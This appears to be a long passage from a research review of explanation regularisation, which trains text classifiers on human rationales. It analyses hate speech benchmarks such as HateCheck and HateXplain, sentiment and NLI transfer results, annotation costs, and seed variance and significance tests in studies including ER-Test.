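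In the harmless post "My Muslim neighbours are kind", a model that treats "Muslim" as a sign of hate might give the word a contribution of −0.05 to the correct label, "not hateful". After scaling, the word's score is 0.007, almost exactly on target, so squared error barely penalises the bias. If the word had no influence, its score would be 0.5 and the penalty would be larger. On harmless posts, which made up about 87% of the Stormfront training data in Kennedy and colleagues' split, the loss therefore rewards the bias it is supposed to remove. Order loss avoids this because it is zero when "Muslim" scores 0.5 and every other word scores at least as high. This explanation is untested and assumes that the code works as the paper describes.

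Order loss's gains are also uncertain. Its gap on Stormfront was half the baseline's, but the baseline's gap varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.58) that this could be chance. The gains on Gab are much larger than the variation between seeds, but a model could achieve them by flagging fewer posts, which would both raise accuracy and shrink the gap. In Kennedy and colleagues' Gab training data, 8.3% of posts are hateful, so a model that never flagged anything would be right 91.7% of the time. If ER-Test's Gab posts are similar, the baseline is less accurate than such a model, and order loss is only about a point more accurate. The share of hateful posts that each model caught would show whether order loss simply flagged less, but ER-Test reports only accuracy and the gap.

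### HateCheck: hate and mere mention

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of functional tests that measures both kinds of mistake. The researchers took the format from CheckList and chose the abilities to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. The set has 3,728 short cases in 29 tests, 18 with hateful cases and 11 with non-hateful ones. Five annotators judged each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and all others from the same template.

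Each non-hateful case is a small edit of a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". A model that flags every sentence containing "immigrants" gets only the hateful case right, while a model that flags almost nothing gets only the non-hateful case right. The researchers made most cases by filling templates with the same seven groups, so they can also compare a model's accuracy between groups.

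HateCheck tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two BERT models trained on collections of tweets known as Davidson and Founta after their first authors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct label | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
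| Neutral mention ("We are a group of …") | not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive mention ("I love …") | not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

The Davidson model flagged almost 80% of the neutral mentions. SiftNinja flagged none of them, but only because it rarely flags anything; it caught 9% of the hateful cases overall. A penalty on group names would not obviously fix the errors on the negation and quotation tests, since the sentences in those tests also contain phrases like "deserves to die".

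HateCheck also found a bias in the other direction. On templates filled in with the names of the seven groups, the Davidson model was right about 70% of the time for six of them but only 35% for women, mostly because it missed hate. Reducing the influence of the word "women" would not help and might make the problem worse.

This second bias has lasted longer than the first. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck by prompting them, without training them for the task. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and non-hateful cases) of at least 0.953, so each must have got over 90% of the non-hateful cases right. But two of them missed hate against women more often than they missed the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The model with the larger gap often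 explained the sentence about women as personal dislike, but an identical sentence about another group as an attack on that group. Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

### Training on highlighted posts

A word list can only mark words for a model to ignore. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected ordinary human rationales for about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and for the first two labels they or other annotators highlighted the words that justified the choice. On average, they highlighted about five and a half of a post's 23 tokens. Slurs and group names are among the words they highlighted most often, so training on these rationales directs a model towards some of the words that Kennedy and colleagues penalised.

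Training BERT's attention on human highlights seemed to reduce group bias. One measure of this bias, used by Mathew and colleagues, is the chance that a model scores a toxic post that doesn't mention a given group as more toxic than a normal post that does. Averaged over groups, with the most weight on those where the model did worst, it rose from 0.709 to 0.745. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.8%. The treatment of normal posts may explain the fall in bias. Normal posts have no highlights, so Mathew and colleagues trained the model to spread its attention evenly over their words, which discourages it from singling out a group name.

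In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) applied their attention loss only to hateful and offensive posts. The loss made the model's attention match the highlights much better, but changing its weight hardly affected F1 or their main measure of group bias. That fits the explanation, although the two studies differ in other ways.

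The natural next step would be to train on HateXplain's rationales and test on HateCheck, but most recent work has tested on held-back posts from the training datasets. Eilertsen and colleagues did this, as did Qureshi, Khan and colleagues in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026). Qureshi and colleagues compared four attribution methods on HateXplain and found accuracies between 78% and 80%, against 78% for the baseline. *xList-Hate* (2026) trains on HateXplain and evaluates on HateCheck, but it studies a checklist-based detector, not ER.

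*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) includes one transfer test. Training a smaller relative of BERT on HateXplain's rationales raised its performance on HatEval by 0.47% and lowered its accuracy on HateXplain by 0.8%. The plausibility of the model's explanations rose by only about 1.1%, so the training had changed them very little, and a large effect on HatEval would have been surprising.

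### Different definitions of hate

Hate speech datasets define hate differently, so a model that transfers poorly between them has not necessarily learned a bad rule. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) found that most of the datasets it covers do not explicitly document the definition they use. *DefVerify* (2024) cites earlier findings that similar posts can receive different labels when definitions differ.

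Studies differ on whether offensive language counts as hateful, and this can affect a model's HateCheck results. Qureshi and colleagues combined HateXplain's hateful and offensive posts into one class for the model to detect, whereas Röttger and colleagues counted offensive tweets as not hateful when they prepared the Davidson data. HateCheck follows the narrower definition, under which "You make me sick" is not hateful because it attacks an individual and not a protected group. A model that had learned the broader definition perfectly might well flag it, which HateCheck would count as an error. Wang and Song found that mistakes shared by all four of their models were concentrated on this kind of abuse.

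This problem can distort a comparison between an ER model and a baseline, even though the labels are the same for both. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test posts are rude without targeting any group, and that such posts are labelled hateful in the training data but not in the test data. The baseline flags all 100, as it was trained to do, and the ER model flags 60. If the two models classify every other post identically, the ER model's accuracy on the test data is four percentage points higher, although it is worse by the definition it was trained on.

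Annotators also disagree within a single dataset. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports agreement among HateXplain's annotators of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Eilertsen and colleagues identified 335 test posts whose labels looked inconsistent, and removing them raised their model's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. But they found these posts by examining the model's predictions, and the accuracies imply that the model had misclassified nearly nine in ten of them. Removing them would therefore have raised accuracy whether or not the labels were wrong.

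This objection applies less to the tests of group-name bias than to an overall transfer score. "We are a group of Muslims" is harmless under any of these definitions, as are the other neutral mentions of groups in HateCheck. If a model trained with ER flags fewer of these sentences but still catches open hatred of the same groups, a difference in definitions is unlikely to be the reason.

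## How the task and the kind and number of rationales change the results

In ER-Test, training on rationales raised scores on unseen data for both sentiment analysis and NLI. Katakkar and colleagues found a benefit for sentiment only, and one of their NLI models got clearly worse. They trained BERT and ELECTRA, another model of the same generation, with five seeds each, and tried two ways of using the rationales:

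- In the joint method, the model learns to label the text and also to mark the words a person would mark. The two outputs share most of the network, but the label need not depend on the marked words.
- In the extract-then-classify method, one model learns which words to keep, with the human rationales as a guide, and a separate classifier sees only those words.

Neither method compares human rationales with an attribution method's output, so both are closely related to ER but are not ER. The training data for sentiment were 1,200 film reviews in which Zaidan and colleagues' annotators had highlighted passages. For NLI, they were 6,318 pairs from e-SNLI, all labelled either entailment or contradiction.

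| Model and test set | Labels only | Joint | Extract-then-classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment (accuracy)** | | | |
| BERT, film reviews (in-distribution) | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| BERT, Amazon | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 |
| BERT, Yelp | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
| ELECTRA, film reviews (in-distribution) | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| ELECTRA, Amazon | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| ELECTRA, Yelp | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
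| **NLI (F1)** | | | |
| BERT, e-SNLI (in-distribution) | 88.7 | 89.8 | 77.7 |
| BERT, MNLI matched | 69.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| ELECTRA, e-SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| ELECTRA, MNLI matched | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

With extract-then-classify, ELECTRA made a quarter as many mistakes on Yelp as it did with labels alone. The method helped less on short texts. On tweets, both ELECTRA and BERT got slightly worse, and on SST's snippets, ELECTRA gained four points while BERT lost two. This would make sense if the method helps mainly by cutting a long review down to the few relevant passages.

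The baselines left a lot of room for improvement, though. ER-Test's baseline, trained on about 6,900 SST snippets, scored 92% on Yelp, compared with 79% for Katakkar and colleagues' ELECTRA baseline. Their support vector machine, trained on labels alone, was close to guessing on the five unseen datasets, with scores between 48% and 56%. Adding rationales raised its scores by up to 19 points.

On NLI, extract-then-classify does badly even on familiar data, where it lowers both models' scores by more than ten points. A few fragments of a review are usually enough to tell the reviewer's verdict, but the relation between two sentences may depend on any word in either.

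The joint method's effect on ELECTRA is harder to explain. ELECTRA's MNLI score falls by 4.6 points when every training pair has a rationale, and by just as much when only a quarter of them do. This suggests that misleading rationales are not the cause, since more of them should do more damage. Perhaps training the model to produce a second output interferes with labelling. The stopping rule may also contribute. Katakkar and colleagues decided when to stop training using the average of the labelling and word-marking scores, which could favour a model that is good at marking words. BERT's loss of 1.6 points on MNLI is smaller than the variation between seeds.

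### Does the share of marked vocabulary explain the difference?

Katakkar and colleagues suggest that rationales carry less reusable information in NLI, where the same word can support opposite labels in different sentence pairs. Annotators marked about 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, but about 80% of the distinct words in the NLI data.

The idea is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it, because a word that occurs often has more chances to be marked. If annotators mark each occurrence of a word with a probability of 20%, a word that occurs once has a 20% chance of being counted, and a word that occurs seven times has a 79% chance (1 − 0.8⁷). The two datasets could therefore differ this much because photo captions reuse a small vocabulary. By contrast, Kamp and colleagues found that the share of each text that is marked is higher in SST, where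 a program made the marks, than in e-SNLI.

A better test is whether marked words mostly go with the same label in other datasets. Katakkar and colleagues checked this for each marked word that also occurs in another sentiment dataset. About half the words would match by chance, and 65% did in Yelp, 67% in SST and 48% in Amazon. If reusable words explained the gains, the gains should have been smallest on Amazon and largest on SST. Instead, BERT with extract-then-classify gained 14 points on Amazon and lost two on SST.

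Their second explanation is that learning from the marked words might make a model more likely to adopt the word-overlap shortcut, which is to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. In the NLI training data, the two sentences share 25% of their distinct words on average when the label is entailment and 16% when it is contradiction. Among the marked words alone, these figures are 30% and 9%, which makes overlap look like a more reliable sign of entailment than it is. But when Stacey and colleagues trained attention on e-SNLI's explanations, accuracy rose slightly on the HANS pairs, which are designed to defeat this shortcut. If the marks do encourage the shortcut, the effect must depend on how the model uses them.

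### Reconciling the NLI results

The studies differ in almost every way that could affect their results. The table shows one ER variant from ER-Test, the joint method with ELECTRA, and attention supervision with BERT.

| | Joshi and colleagues | Katakkar and colleagues | Stacey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales act on | input times gradient scores | a second output that marks words | attention weights |
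| Model | BigBird | ELECTRA | BERT |
| Training data | e-SNLI | 6,318 e-SNLI pairs | about 550,000 e-SNLI pairs |
| Labels | three | two | three |
| MNLI without rationales | 46.2 | 86.5 | 72.3 |
| MNLI with rationales | 52.4 | 81.9 | 73.2 |

The scores can't be compared directly, because guessing is right half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Even so, the model that was closest to guessing gained the most. The amount of data may also matter, since ELECTRA lost 5.8 points on MNLI with 1,500 training pairs but 4.6 with all 6,318. The loss might shrink further with a dataset as large as the one Stacey and colleagues used. Katakkar and colleagues noticed that the two studies disagree and suggested that the method is the reason, since attention supervision acts directly on the classifier. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't conclude from the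 disagreement that NLI is unsuited to rationales.

Kamp and colleagues tested a single method, attention supervision, on more tasks. They trained four models on 14 versions of six tasks and mostly tested them on data similar to their training data. Attention supervision raised the average score on six to eight of the versions, depending on the model. Which tasks benefited also varied by model. On HateXplain, ModernBERT improved by 22% and BERT by 1%, but ModernBERT started from an F1 score of only 0.50, and its score with rationales (0.61) was still lower than BERT's without them (0.66). The task matters, but its effect is hard to separate from how well the model learns the task without rationales.

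### How informative the marks are

Before training on rationales, one can check whether they contain useful information by giving an ordinary trained model only the marked words. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) did this in *What to Learn, and How* with MultiRC, a dataset in which the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. BERT was right 68% of the time with the full text and 74% of the time with the text cut down to the human rationale, apparently because the cut removed distracting sentences.

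They then removed marked words from the rationales at random, and the advantage over the full text disappeared once about 40% were gone. Randomly adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A similar pattern appears in HateXplain, where several people marked each post. Kamp and colleagues compared training on every word that at least one annotator had marked with training on only the words that all of them had marked. Using every marked word worked at least as well for all four models, and it improved ModernBERT by 22%, compared with 14% when using only the words everyone had marked. An annotator who stops after finding enough evidence may therefore do more harm than one who marks too much.

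Individual rationales also vary in quality. For 26% of the MultiRC examples, the model got the answer wrong when it saw only the marked words, and for about a quarter of these it would have been right with the full text. Carton and colleagues therefore tried training methods that ignore unhelpful rationales and penalise missing words more than extra ones. These methods improved accuracy on familiar data by 3% for MultiRC but only 0.4% for e-SNLI.

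Annotators for e-SNLI received different instructions for each label, so their choice of words to mark can give the label away. After BERT had also trained on texts cut down to the marked words, it labelled nearly 100% of such texts correctly. That accuracy makes the rationales look excellent, but a model cannot use the clue at test time, when it receives plain text. This is a more specific reason to expect little from e-SNLI's rationales than the share of vocabulary they cover.

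### Word lists

Marking every training example is expensive, so Joshi and colleagues tested whether a word list would work as well for sentiment. They merged two published lists, AFINN and SenticNet, into a single list of about 170,000 words and phrases, leaving out 136 on which the two disagreed. About 7% of SST's training sentences contained none of the listed words, and for those the models learned from the labels alone.

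The table compares the list with SST's own rationales, using input times gradient. The last two columns are unscaled averages calculated from the individual functional tests, with and without the erratic "add reducers" test.

| Loss | Rationales | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | Failure rate (%) | Without "add reducers" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | SST's own | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
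| Absolute error | word list | 92.02 | 94.10 | 95.83 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Huber | SST's own | 90.43 | 92.38 | 91.83 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Huber | word list | 91.05 | 93.88 | 94.00 | 9.6 | 7.9 |

On the unseen datasets, the list does about as well as SST's rationales with absolute error and better with Huber loss. With attention, it does slightly worse. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the list contains general sentiment words that are useful anywhere, while SST's rationales also contain words specific to that dataset.

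They report that word lists also match or beat SST's own rationales on the film review contrast sets, but some of these figures can't be right. For attention with Huber loss and the word list, accuracy is 91.12% on the original reviews and 91.94% on the edited ones. The model must therefore get both reviews right in at least 83.06% of the pairs, yet the reported consistency is 79.58%. The figures for input times gradient with Huber loss have the same problem. The most believable figures are for attention with absolute error, where consistency is 83.47% with the word list and 81.28% with SST's own rationales.

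On functional tests, Joshi and colleagues conclude the opposite. They suggest that harder cases require rationales written for each example, because only one model trained with the word list beat the baseline, the one using attention with absolute error. This conclusion depends on their scaled averages. With absolute error, the list does worse on ten of the 17 tests, but usually by less than two points, and scaling magnifies these small differences. The unscaled averages show no consistent advantage for SST's own rationales, and with Huber loss the list does clearly better. Much of that improvement comes from negative-to-positive edits, where the failure rate is 32% with the list and 59% without it.

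SST's own rationales come from phrase ratings, so this is also not quite a comparison between human highlighting and a word list. Any benefit from those ratings over a list is too small to show up reliably in these tests, so a free word list is a sensible first choice for sentiment.

### How many examples need rationales

Joshi and colleagues next gave the model rationales for only 5%, 15% or 50% of the SST training examples, using input times gradient with absolute error. They chose the examples at random or with one of four rules based on a baseline model. Two rules pick the examples where the baseline gives the correct label the lowest or highest probability. The other two pick the examples where the most important words, according to the machine rationale, have the lowest or highest importance scores. Choosing the examples with the lowest importance scores worked best on unseen data.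 No word stands out in the baseline's rationales for these examples, so human rationales might add the most there.

| Examples with rationales | Movies accuracy | IMDb consistency | Failure rate (%) | Without "add reducers" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.83 | 73.90 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| 5%, random | 92.39 | 76.05 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| 5%, lowest importance | 96.50 | 81.56 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| 15%, lowest importance | 95.33 | 80.87 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
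| 50%, lowest importance | 93.50 | 77.05 | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| All | 95.50 | 81.48 | 9.3 | 8.2 |

With well-chosen examples, about 350 rationales do as well as the full set of about 6,900 on Movies and on the contrast sets. On the functional tests, only the full set clearly beats the baseline. This time the result does not depend on the scaling, because the full set also has a lower unscaled average than all fifteen partial sets, fourteen of which are worse than the baseline.

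Relying on one kind of test would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about how many examples to mark. The results on unseen datasets and contrast sets suggest that marking more than 5% is unnecessary, but the functional tests suggest that marking only 5% is pointless. On the individual functional tests, the model trained with rationales for only 5% of the examples fails 39% of negative-to-positive edits, much like the model with all the rationales and far below the baseline's 60%. But it fails 48% of positive-to-negative edits with distractors, compared with 35% for the model with all the rationales and 32% for the baseline. It may lean towards predicting "positive", which need not hurt its accuracy on ordinary reviews.

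Oddly, giving the model rationales for 50% of the training examples produces worse results than 5% on every measure in the table. This may be partly because Joshi and colleagues made sure that at least a third of every batch of 32 had rationales, so that the explanation loss would not be too weak. At 5%, only 350 examples have rationales, so the model trains on each of them nearly ten times for every pass through the rest of the data, using its label as well as its rationale each time. The 5% result could therefore come partly from repeating a useful selection of sentences. The study did not test this by repeating the same sentences without the explanation loss.

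The usual tuning on SST's development set would not have found the best rule either. At 5%, it would have picked random selection, which had the highest accuracy on that set (93.58%) but gains much less on Movies than lowest importance does. Lowest importance was second from last on the development set (92.62%).

Katakkar and colleagues also found that a few hundred rationales can be enough to improve accuracy on unseen data. With the joint method and rationales for a quarter of the 1,200 reviews, BERT's accuracy on Amazon rose from 78.1% to 85.3%, a slightly larger gain than with all the rationales. They summarise the gain as about six points on both Amazon and Yelp for both models, but BERT's accuracy on Yelp hardly changed (86.8% to 86.9%). They suspect that using fewer rationales helps in the same way as choosing better settings, because it changes the balance between learning the labels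 and learning the rationales. If so, keeping all the rationales but giving them less weight could have a similar effect.

### Is an hour better spent on rationales or on labels?

Even a useful rationale may not be worth collecting if the annotator could use the time to label another example. Joshi and colleagues timed crowd workers as they annotated 200 SST examples. A label took 141 seconds on average, a rationale for an example with a known label took 110, and both together took 263. Starting from 1,000 labelled examples, the researchers then compared three ways to use more annotation time: labelling new examples, adding rationales to the existing ones, or annotating new examples with both. They conclude that 30 minutes spent on rationales gives about the same performance on unseen datasets as 24 hours spent on labels.

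The table shows the number of annotations for each budget, with consistency on the film review contrast sets in brackets. With no extra annotation, consistency is 71.84%.

| Extra time | Labels | Rationales | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 (68.17) | 5 (73.82) | 2 (65.00) |
| 30 minutes | 13 (68.74) | 16 (72.15) | 7 (65.22) |
| 5 hours | 128 (71.58) | 163 (72.40) | 68 (74.48) |
| 24 hours | 615 (71.56) | 783 (73.39) | 328 (70.67) |
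| 48 hours | 1,229 (77.12) | 1,556 (73.39) | 657 (78.74) |

Here, too, 30 minutes spent annotating rationales matches 24 hours spent annotating labels, but only because neither differs noticeably from adding no annotations at all. Joshi and colleagues observe that on unseen datasets, labels need at least 24 hours of annotation to bring a clear improvement, so the comparison is made just before they start to help. By 48 hours, labels do much better than rationales.

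The five rationales added to 1,000 examples in the first ten minutes of annotation appear to raise consistency by two points, but runs without extra annotation have a standard deviation of almost seven points. The advantage also shrinks with 163 rationales, which is hard to explain if the information in the rationales is what helps.

Some of the reported results cannot be correct. The rationale scores for 24 and 48 hours are identical, down to the standard deviations, on the contrast sets, the functional tests and the development set. The 48-hour budget also requires 1,556 rationales, although there are only 1,000 examples to mark. Joshi and colleagues write that rationales lower performance on the contrast sets at every budget below 48 hours and then raise it significantly, but that pattern is in the column for labels. They also call 30 minutes of labels by far the best label budget on the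 functional tests, but all 17 figures for it are copied from the model trained on all of SST with rationales.

The time estimates are also doubtful. Workers received $0.25 per label and, according to the paper, at least $16 an hour, which allows at most 56 seconds per label. The recorded 141 seconds may include time when the page was open but the worker was idle. At the same hourly rate, a $0.30 rationale could take up to 68 seconds, so it is unclear whether rationales are quicker than labels.

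The study used the crowd workers' annotations only to estimate these times. The training labels and rationales came from SST itself, so differences between the new and original annotators can't be why small label budgets hurt, though the researchers suggest this. The study therefore also measures annotation time for one kind of rationale but trains on another, since the workers highlighted words, while SST's marks come from phrase ratings.

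The strongest evidence for rationales is in the 48-hour row, where 657 new examples with labels and rationales do at least as well as 1,229 with labels alone. The 1.6-point difference is about as large as the variation between seeds, so the two are best treated as equal. Rationales might be worth collecting when suitable new texts are scarce, but this study gives no good reason to collect them instead of more labels.

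## Random seeds, weak baselines and choosing a model

Most of the ER-Test results are averages of three training runs. That is usually enough on familiar text, where runs hardly differ. On unfamiliar text, two runs of the same method with different seeds can differ by more than the average gain from ER.

### Why runs disagree on unfamiliar text

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. They differed far more on HANS, whose sentence pairs were built to expose reliance on word overlap. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

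The standard deviation on these pairs was 17 points, so an average of three runs has a standard error of about 10 points (17/√3). Two groups of three runs would typically differ by about 11 points even if both were trained the same way.

McCoy and colleagues suggest, much as D'Amour and colleagues do, that many sets of weights fit MNLI equally well and that chance decides which one a run ends up with. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. They found that the models that did well on these pairs and the models that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them, so a model that fails is not simply one that stopped training too early.

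Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models ten times each and compared more test sets. After adjusting for the size of each set, they found that scores on a test of numerical reasoning varied up to 27 times as much as scores on MNLI. SNLI-hard was much more stable. They attribute the instability mainly to test examples that resemble one another, because a model that changes its answer to one of them tends to change its answers to many. For a test set of *n* examples,

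variance of accuracy = (1/*n*²) × (sum of the variances of single examples + sum of the covariances between examples)

The covariance of two examples is positive if models tend to get both right or both wrong. Suppose a set has 1,000 examples and each is answered correctly in half of all runs. If the answers are unrelated, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If every pair of examples has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 16 points, because the set contains almost half a million pairs.

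The same thing seems to happen in sentiment analysis. The table uses the baseline from Ferreira and colleagues' fifteen-seed study. The third column gives the largest standard deviation we would expect if mistakes on different texts were unrelated, treating macro F1 as accuracy.

| Test set | Texts | Expected at most | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (in-distribution) | 1,821 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Yelp | 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
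| IMDb | 5,000 | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| Movies | 399 | 1.43 | 4.38 |

The variation between runs on SST is no larger than unrelated mistakes would produce, but on the unseen datasets it is three to four times as large. A bad run must therefore be making related mistakes on many reviews. It might, for example, predict one label too often.

### Are ER-Test's gains significant?

Joshi and colleagues checked their gains with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both sets of runs vary equally. They counted a gain as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a gain at least that large would have a probability below 5% if ER had no effect.

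The published averages and standard deviations are enough to repeat the calculation. On Yelp, input times gradient with absolute error scored 94.55 (standard deviation 0.30), and the baseline scored 92.07 (standard deviation 2.66).

1. Divide each squared standard deviation by the number of runs: 0.30²/3 = 0.030 and 2.66²/3 = 2.359.
2. Add the two and take the square root to get the standard error of the difference: √2.389 = 1.55.
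3. Divide the gain by the standard error: *t* = 2.48/1.55 = 1.6.
4. Calculate the degrees of freedom, which reflect how well so few runs can pin down the variation: 2.389²/(0.030²/2 + 2.359²/2) = 2.05.
5. Look up the one-sided p-value for this *t* and these degrees of freedom, which is about 0.12.

The next table gives the same calculation for other results with input times gradient.

| Loss and test set | Gain | Standard error | *t* | p-value |
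|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, Amazon | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.63 | 0.12 |
| Absolute error, Yelp | 2.48 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 0.12 |
| Absolute error, Movies | 5.67 | 3.99 | 1.42 | 0.14 |
| Absolute error, MNLI | 6.26 | 3.63 | 1.73 | 0.08 |
| Squared error, MNLI | 8.08 | 2.96 | 2.73 | 0.03 |
| Squared error, e-SNLI (in-distribution) | 2.80 | 0.94 | 2.99 | 0.02 |

These results don't match what Joshi and colleagues report. They give input times gradient with absolute error as an example of a significant improvement on unseen data, but by this calculation it isn't significant on any of the four unseen datasets. They also write that no ER model was significantly better than the baseline on familiar data, but here five of the six losses with input times gradient are significantly better on e-SNLI, all with p-values below 0.03. It is unclear why the published figures lead to different conclusions.

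On Movies, the baseline varied so much that no ER model could have shown a significant improvement. Even a model that scored 100% in all three runs would have had a p-value of 0.06. If the test set has 200 reviews, as the rounding of the scores suggests, the baseline's average and standard deviation fit only two sets of scores: 82%, 93.5% and 94%, or 83.5%, 89% and 97%. Either way, one bad run pulled the average down. Running the baseline more often would have fixed this with little extra compute, since all eighteen ER variants are compared with the same three baseline runs.

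Eighteen variants and four unseen datasets make 72 comparisons. If ER did nothing, we would still expect three or four to be significant at the 0.05 level (72 × 0.05 = 3.6). Four are, all on MNLI with input times gradient. These effects could be real, since each is a gain of about eight or nine points and the same four loss functions also give significant results on e-SNLI. But all four are compared with the same baseline, so one unlucky set of baseline runs could have produced them all.

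### Fifteen seeds instead of three

Ferreira and colleagues mostly found smaller gains than ER-Test did. They trained models with attention, input times gradient, and attention rollout, an attribution method that combines the attention weights of all layers. Across the three methods, there are twelve comparisons with the baseline on unseen data. Only one is statistically significant under Welch's test, a gain of 0.7 points for attention on Yelp (p ≈ 0.01). Attention on Movies comes close, with a gain of 2.1 points (p = 0.06).

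ER had a clearer effect on how much the runs varied. The table gives the standard deviation across the fifteen seeds.

| Training | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon films and TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.38 | 0.99 | 1.63 | 0.89 |
| Input times gradient | 3.37 | 0.54 | 1.44 | 0.92 |
| Attention | 2.44 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Attention rollout | 2.71 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

ER reduced the variation in eleven of the twelve comparisons. From the distribution of the scores, Ferreira and colleagues conclude that one benefit of ER is that fewer training runs produce a model that generalises badly. This alone could account for the higher averages. Suppose that twelve of fifteen baseline runs score 93 on Movies and three score 83, for an average of 91. If ER raises the three low scores to 93 and changes nothing else, the average rises to 93, although a typical run is no better.

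The lower variation would still help someone who can train only one model, but rationales may not fully explain it. After tuning, the baseline had a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, while the models trained with attention and input times gradient had 2 × 10⁻⁵, and smaller steps can make training more stable. The rollout models also varied less despite using the baseline's learning rate, which suggests that the learning rate isn't the full explanation either, although they trained for at most 15 passes through the data instead of 25.

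The fifteen-seed results also suggest that the gain of 5.67 points ER-Test found on Movies with input times gradient could have arisen by chance. If the true gain is the 0.1 points that Ferreira and colleagues found, and runs vary as much as theirs did, comparing three runs of each method would show a gain this large about 4% of the time. Among eighteen variants, one such result would not be very surprising. Even fifteen seeds are too few for a dataset like Movies, where a study would need nearly 40 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points.

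### How weak were the baselines?

ER-Test's NLI baseline did far worse on MNLI than the BERT baseline of Stacey and colleagues. It also did badly on the kind of data it was trained on, so poor transfer alone doesn't explain the gap. It scored 76.18 on e-SNLI, while the BERT baseline got 89.77% on SNLI, from which e-SNLI takes its sentence pairs. ER-Test's baseline uses BigBird-Base, a descendant of RoBERTa, so it should do at least as well as BERT. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67% of SNLI right, only about nine points less than ER-Test's baseline scored on e-SNLI.

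The baseline was therefore weak. Training on a small sample of e-SNLI could explain this, but that is a guess. The ER models were also weak, since the best of them reached only 79.11 on e-SNLI. Comparing them with the baseline may still be fair, but we can learn little from it about a model that already gets 90% of SNLI right.

ER-Test's baseline is weakest on MNLI. This is a particular problem because all four unseen-data gains that are statistically significant under Welch's test are also on MNLI.

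Joshi and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on finding names of people, places and organisations in text. They trained on Reuters news stories and tested on other sources, such as magazines and telephone conversations. Absolute error with input times gradient raised accuracy on the unseen text from 20.78% to 21.73%. The p-value is about 0.02, but both models fail on nearly four fifths of the test, so the gain has little practical value.

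ER-Test's sentiment baseline also looks too low on Yelp. It scored 2.3 points less than the baseline of Ferreira and colleagues, whose runs had a standard deviation of 0.99. An average of three such runs would have a standard error of 0.57, so ER-Test's figure is about four standard errors below theirs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although occasional very bad runs make such a gap somewhat more likely than this calculation implies. The two studies also used different learning rates for the baseline and may have used different samples of reviews.

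### Choosing a model without unfamiliar data

When some runs generalise well and others badly, choosing between them by development-set score, the usual method, barely works even for familiar data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of BERT-Base on a dataset of paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best development scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The runs' test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 with an unlimited supply of similar examples. Most of the apparent differences between runs were therefore due to chance in which examples the test set contained.

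Models can differ on unfamiliar data in ways that development set scores don't reveal. Zhou and colleagues tracked their NLI models during training and found that scores on MNLI and SNLI rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.95, but had low correlations with scores on the challenge sets. Two successive checkpoints of the same model could score very differently on the numerical reasoning test, so even the choice of when to stop training can greatly affect the results.

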